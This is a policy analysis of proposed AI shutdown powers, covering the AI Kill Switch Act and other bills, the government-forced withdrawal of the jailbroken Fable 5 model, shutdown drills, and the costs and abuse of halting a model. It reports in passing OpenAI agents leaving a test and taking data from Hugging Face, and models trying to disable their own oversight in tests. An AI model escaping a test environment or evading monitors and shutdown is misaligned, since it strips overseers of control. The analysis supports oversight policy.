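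The bill is harder to apply to copies of a model on other companies' clouds. Amazon might itself be a covered company, because the bill applies to whoever operates a model as well as whoever trained it. The Secretary could then send orders to both Anthropic and Amazon. If Amazon did not earn enough from the model to qualify, Anthropic would have to ask Amazon to stop, as Anthropic did in June. A contract requiring Amazon to act within an hour might satisfy the duty to maintain a "technical capability", but this is unclear from the bill.

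The duty could also conflict with the wishes of the Pentagon, which regards a remote switch as a security risk and does not want suppliers to have one for the copies the military uses. SB 1047 had an exception for federal contracts, but the AI Kill Switch Act has none. If the bill applied to the military's copies, the Homeland Security Secretary would need to exclude them by rule or make the military responsible for stopping them.

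Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the withdrawal of Fable 5, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. Amazon had found a jailbreak, but nobody had died or reported $100 million in damage, and the model had not resisted a shutdown. The government would probably still have used the export law, since the bill leaves that power in place.

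### Downloaded copies

The clinic that runs DeepSeek R1 on its own server would not be a covered company, because it offers the model to nobody else and earns far less than $500 million from it. A company that only published weights would probably not be covered either, because a download page does not seem to be a "hosted service". The Secretary must consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions, so a later rule might try to include these companies, but they would still have no way to stop copies on other people's machines.

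The spending threshold would leave out some open models even when a large company hosts them. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million. Unless DeepSeek's earlier experiments cost many times as much, this bill would not require an American cloud company to have a shutdown switch for R1, even if the company sold access to millions of people.

Lieu seems to have had hosted models in mind. In a television interview, he argued that Congress should hurry because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (reported in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill fits that problem fairly well, but it would have no effect on someone who retrained an open model to hack companies.

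### An incident during testing

The sponsors also cited the break-in at Hugging Face. Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by" both that incident and the June withdrawal. But a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so the break-in may not qualify, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time.

The sponsors may not have had this case in mind when they wrote the exclusion. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and a week before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a repost of a Politico report, describes the bill as coming days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The bill was introduced then, but it was apparently drafted before the disclosure.

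The exclusion makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown to study these behaviours. If every such result were a covered incident, companies would have to report their safety research as emergencies, and some would do less of it.

A lawyer for the government could still argue that the July attack falls under the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test environment. OpenAI's lawyer would reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

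Even on the government's reading, the bill's reporting deadline would have been too late in July. OpenAI knew of suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June. If that had been a covered incident, the company would have had 15 days to report it, until 12 July. By then the agents had already obtained confidential data from Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI noticed the unusual activity on 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August.

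### Emergency powers in the December bills

Three broader bills were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In the table, "none reported" means that the article describes no such duty or time limit.

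| Bill | Who must have a switch | Who may stop a model | How fast | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | None reported | Commerce Department | None reported for the revised bill | Downloaded copies |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | None reported | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Before release | Downloaded copies, and faults that appear only after approval unless the regulator can also withdraw it |
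| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | None reported | Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders almost as soon as the bill becomes law | Downloaded copies |

Under the original FRONTIER Act, from July, private evaluators licensed by the government would have audited developers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then have issued an emergency order. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Disobeying an order could have cost a company up to $10 million.

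The July FRONTIER Act would have let the government act before anyone was hurt, but only against a very large danger, which might include a model that could help to make a pathogen. The AI Kill Switch Act has a much lower threshold for harm, but it applies only after something has gone wrong. It would cover a model that concealed a minor action from its monitors.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues regard as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Approval is most valuable for open-weight models, because the government can refuse while the developer still holds the only copies. For a hosted model, the government also needs to be able to act after release, when users may find faults that the evaluators missed.

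Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before public release or internal use, so it could have covered the models behind the July attack. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, calls the power to stop a model "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

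The timing of the SAFE AI Act is odd, however, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start 18 months later. During that time, the government could order a halt but would lack many of the evaluations it might use to decide when to do so. It would have to rely on warnings from companies, as it did with Amazon's in June.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden them in three areas. If Congress keeps the newer approach of leaving those laws in place, California could require a shutdown capability even if federal law only creates the power to order its use.

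A confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A court hearing gives a company more protection than a petition to the official who has just ordered it to stop. But a judge would need time to read the evidence, and the model would presumably keep running until the judge ruled. Anthropic promised to revise a different part of the bill, the wording that would have overridden some state laws.

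### Would a compulsory switch change anything?

One argument for a mandate is that companies can now choose whether to have a shutdown switch. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, points out in Lieu's announcement that no law guarantees that developers "can actually shut a system down". A company under commercial pressure might neglect a shutdown system that it hopes never to use. In Perez's review of AI incidents, most cases involving agents lacked a technical means of stopping them, which suggests that leaving the matter to companies has not worked well for agents.

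Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that a switch is also good for business, because customers will trust companies that can control their agents. If he is right, most developers will build one anyway and the law will cost them little. The mandate would then matter mainly for companies whose customers don't ask about shutdowns. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported the requirement, though voters can't judge whether a switch would work.

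The legal research group LawAI supports legislation for another reason. It objects to the government restricting an AI company through improvised and "potentially legally questionable" powers, without due process. The AI Kill Switch Act would help because it specifies which official decides, which kinds of incident justify an order and which court reviews it.

On the other hand, shutting a model off has rarely been the slowest part of stopping it. OpenAI took more than 11 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet, while its new shutdown system is meant to stop a model in 35 seconds. A law that requires a shutdown system but not monitoring would speed up the stage that already takes the least time. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses detection only through its reporting rule, which applies after a company knows about an incident.

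The companies the mandate covers are also the ones most likely to have a way to shut down their models already. Any company that serves a model from its own machines can stop serving it, even if the process is clumsy. The mandate might still improve the harder parts of a shutdown, such as finding every internal copy, reaching every reseller and proving that nothing is still running. OpenAI needed about ten days for that in July. A demonstration in which an engineer presses a button and one chatbot stops would not show whether a company can do these things.

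### Drills and audits

SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act differ in how they check that a developer has a working shutdown capability. From 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it had met all its duties, including the duty to have a shutdown capability. The developer would have published the audit report with secrets removed, and a senior officer would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. But the bill did not expressly require the developer to switch anything off, so an auditor might have accepted a well-written procedure.

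The AI Kill Switch Act requires an audit only after the Secretary has ordered a company to act and the company has confirmed that it complied. The first full test of a company's switch could therefore come during a real emergency. The Secretary could investigate earlier, or include drills in the rules for companies, but the bill requires neither.

American hospitals run their backup generators under load every month, because a generator that has passed an inspection may still fail to start. A developer could similarly test its ability to shut down a model by stopping it on a small group of servers while others take over its work, and customers might not notice.

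One successful drill is weak evidence. Suppose a switch fails in a fraction *p* of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses this to find the highest failure rate that would still be plausible after a year without a failed drill. At any higher rate, the chance of such a year would be below 5 per cent.

| Drills in a year, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
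|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 365 | 0.8% |

An annual drill could therefore catch a switch that almost never works, but not one that fails a fifth of the time. Daily drills, which a developer could automate, would be far more convincing. But assuming that the drills are independent is optimistic, because a hundred drills on the same group of servers would all miss a copy of the model that nobody had listed.

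Small drills also leave out the steps that involve other companies. To test those steps, a developer could withdraw an old, little-used model everywhere at once, including from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while outsiders kept sending it requests until none were answered. Willison's script unintentionally ran the outsiders' part of this test in June, when it recorded an answer from Fable 5 more than four and a half hours after the order. That record is more useful to a regulator than a company's own estimate. A planned test would need several accounts in different countries, some long jobs already under way and a search for internal copies.

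Drills of this kind do not show how the switch would perform against a model that tries to defeat it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, notes in Lieu's announcement that models have tried to disable their own oversight in controlled tests. A more demanding drill would test whether the switch still worked when a model in an isolated environment had the chance to interfere. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a failure in that drill would not be a covered incident, so the company would not have to report it.

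Frontier developers may have outside auditors before any of these bills passes. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could easily ask for a shutdown drill.

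## What a shutdown costs and how the power can be abused

Before the US government issued its order on 12 June 2026, officials urged Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), apparently a repost of a Politico report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Anthropic could have withdrawn the model that afternoon but didn't until the government forced it to.

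### Why a developer may keep a model running

A developer pays for a halt immediately, in lost revenue and angry customers. Most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people, and it may never happen. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that criminals will use a flaw in a model to cause $2 billion of damage, and that a halt to repair the flaw would cost the developer $30 million. The expected damage is:

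0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million

The shutdown would prevent $100 million in expected damage, which is more than it would cost. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of that damage, its own expected loss is $10 million. That is less than the shutdown would cost it, so it saves money by leaving the model running.

But if the criminals could do 80 per cent of the damage with another company's model, the halt would prevent only $20 million of expected damage, less than it would cost. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it said that other public models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The argument also served Anthropic's financial interests, since investors had just valued the company at $965 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

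Other companies that can stop a model may also have money at stake. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Amazon still warned the government, but there is no public sign that it withdrew Fable 5 from its own cloud before Anthropic asked it to.

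### What the June withdrawal cost

Nobody appears to have published a total for the losses. Anthropic's share prospectus lists the June order among the government actions that could recur and damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also warns of "material revenue losses", but that seems to refer to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the suspension had cut the chance of Anthropic selling shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to 78 per cent. That estimate concerns delay and doesn't measure lost sales.

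Customers lost a working service. The consultancy Gartner warns in *First Take* that a business process tied to a single model stops when the model does. If a business sells that process to clients, they may hold the business responsible.

Some of those customers were using the models to defend software. Krikorian reports that the team behind the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Mythos Preview found them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and programmers had repaired 97 of them, or about 6 per cent. The order did not name Mythos Preview, an earlier model, so these figures show how useful such models can be but do not measure what defenders lost in 18 days. The figures also suggest that many projects already had more reported flaws than they could repair, so a short pause in finding new ones may have mattered little to them.

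### Users who want a model back

Users can also get a developer to reverse a withdrawal. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder or worse for their work, and some said they had lost a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He later said suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

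OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because of a danger, and programmers could still use it through the API, so the company could easily give way to users who wanted it back. But in April, OpenAI had had to roll back an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. If a developer withdrew a model because people were becoming unhealthily attached to it, those people would probably be among the first to demand its return.

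OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. By its count, only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model each day. Some protested, but the company did not reverse the decision. The six-month wait made the withdrawal easier, but a developer can't wait that long when a model is dangerous.

### Making a halt cheaper

A developer is more likely to stop a model if doing so is less disruptive. To limit the disruption, it can move customers to a fallback model or restrict the model in stages while it investigates. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1 million requests an hour, ten of them harmful, and the investigation takes 24 hours. Switching to an older model could keep 90 per cent of ordinary requests running, and the older model would refuse all the harmful ones. If the developer instead disabled only the model's ability to run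 code, it would block 5 per cent of ordinary requests and 90 per cent of harmful ones.

| Response | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 240 | 0 |
| Cap traffic at 20% of normal | 48 | 19.2 million |
| Disable the feature | 24 | 1.2 million |
| Move everyone to the older model | 0 | 2.4 million |
| Halt with no fallback | 0 | 24 million |

The general cap performs badly because it blocks honest and harmful requests in the same proportion. It may do even worse in practice, since attackers can retry or open more accounts. Gartner also warns that heavy rate limits can stop a customer's business process. Disabling the feature affects the fewest customers, but the developer has to know which feature is responsible. Even then, 24 harmful answers are too many if one could help someone make a pathogen.

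The older model looks like the best choice here because the example assumes that it works. In practice, it may have the same fault, as Claude Opus 4.0 did in August 2025, or there may be too few chips to serve everyone who moves to it. Customers also need to have tested it with their own software, and a hospital that hasn't may reasonably prefer no answers to answers from a model it has never tried.

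### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said the government asked Amodei to fix the flaw or take the model down, and "Dario refused", as quoted by New Kerala (2026). Sacks also said the government issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

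Other officials described the order similarly. One told Politico that it was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", the privacy association IAPP reports. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof".

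Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House also suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore explain the timing of the order better than it explains why the government wanted one.

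The strongest part of the government's case is that it asked Anthropic first. Anthropic could have taken the model down for a weekend while both sides examined the evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks Anthropic should have done so, even though he denies that there was a jailbreak and writes that Amazon's supposed trick was the instruction "fix this code".

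### Anthropic's case and its supporters

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. The two sides may be describing the same call, because an official who wants a model offline that afternoon could easily take a request for more time as a refusal. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

In its statement that night, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

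Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit that had alarmed officials. These results support Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, though they don't rule out a more serious use of the same technique.

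Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Stamos explained that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which is code that shows how a flaw works. Defenders use such code too, and only the Mythos models could turn it into a complete automated attack.

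The letter's two main claims are in tension. If other models could do the same work, attackers lost little when Fable 5 went offline, but defenders could switch to those models too. Both claims hold only if Fable 5 was better at other defensive work than at the behaviour Amazon reported. The signatories also feared longer-term harm. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports warnings from experts that developers may try to avoid a similar order by removing abilities defenders rely on.

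Krikorian objected more to the lack of rules for making the decision than to the decision itself. He was inclined to believe the officials who had seen the evidence. But the government had published no threshold for switching off a model and no technical finding, and it offered no independent review or way to contest the order's scope. He wanted all of these in place before anyone used such a power again. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of them.

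### What remains undisclosed

The government's letter did not describe the danger in any detail. Amazon's report and the NSA's assessment of it do not appear to be public. Fox Business says five other companies also found a way past the safeguards, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Outsiders can't tell whether these were separate findings or several companies repeating the same one.

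Semafor could not establish who had gained access to Mythos, how they did it or how the White House found out. The settlement's terms are also vague. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Another developer could not tell from this how good its own safeguards would have to be.

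### Protection or punishment

Giving a few people the power to shut down a model quickly can protect the public, but an official can also use that power to punish a critic. Suspicion of this was natural in June because Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. The company had refused to drop its limits on military use, and Sacks had accused it of "fear-mongering" the previous October. Anthropic had also consulted a security researcher whom officials dismissed as a "radical Democrat" after the shutdown, according to Axios. The government also left rival models with the same reported ability online.

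Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and some of the evidence supports him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Officials could also argue that Fable 5 needed stricter treatment than its rivals because a more powerful model lay behind its safeguards. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, which is a drawback of acting without published reasons.

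Companies can also misuse their power to cut off access. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than five days' notice by Windsurf's account, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A supplier may choose its customers, but a developer that provides a widely used model can seriously harm a competitor by cutting off its access.

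Safeguards make abuse harder, usually at some cost in time. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Inventing a justification afterwards | An hour or two |
| Published threshold | Singling out one company | None to write it during the emergency, but hours or days to show that a model meets it |
| Second approver | One official acting alone | Minutes to hours |
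| Court review before the halt | Stopping a model without evidence | Hours to days |
| Court review after the halt | Keeping an unjustified order in force | None |

A second approver helps only if that person is independent. In June, officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House all seem to have supported the order, so another signature from the administration would have changed nothing.

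Setting a threshold requires a way to measure danger. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft one for jailbreaks. It scores how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on new ability. But the companies have an interest in a high threshold, so a government would need to check their scores before adopting them.

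### Review before or after a halt

Suppose criminals are using a hosted model to break into hospital networks, and two more hospitals lose their systems every hour. If a judge needs 24 hours to approve a halt, 48 hospitals lose their systems in the meantime. The government can act at once if a court reviews the halt afterward instead. But if the government has blamed the wrong model, customers lose that model until the court corrects the mistake.

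Now suppose an official orders a company's main model offline because its chief executive has criticised the president. The model earns $10 million a day. A judge who reviewed the order first would ask for evidence, find none and refuse, so the company would lose nothing. If review comes afterwards, the loss depends on how long it takes:

| How the halt ends | Days offline | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
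| A judge refuses it in advance | 0 | $0 |
| The order expires unless a judge extends it | 3 | $30 million |
| The official reconsiders, at the limit in the AI Kill Switch Act | 7 | $70 million |
| The company negotiates, as in June | 18 | $180 million |

The seven-day figure is optimistic, because the official who reconsiders is the one who gave the order.

An order that takes effect at once but soon expires is a reasonable compromise. In an emergency, American law lets the attorney general authorise some secret surveillance immediately, but requires an application to a court within seven days. A government could likewise be allowed to order an AI model shut down for up to three days in an emergency, and need a judge's approval first in all other cases. The law would also have to stop officials from issuing a new order on the same evidence when the old one expires.

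The June order might not have qualified as an emergency. Officials had about a day between Amazon's warning and the letter, which was enough time to write down their reasons and perhaps to find a judge.

Courts are a weaker check when the evidence is secret, because judges often defer to the government on national security. A lawsuit can also end without a ruling once the government lifts the order, as Legion's did. Congress could let such cases continue and allow compensation for an unlawful halt. Neither kind of review would deal with officials who privately threaten a company into withdrawing a model before any order exists. Requiring officials to record requests to withdraw a model, and to disclose them later, would at least leave a record to investigate.
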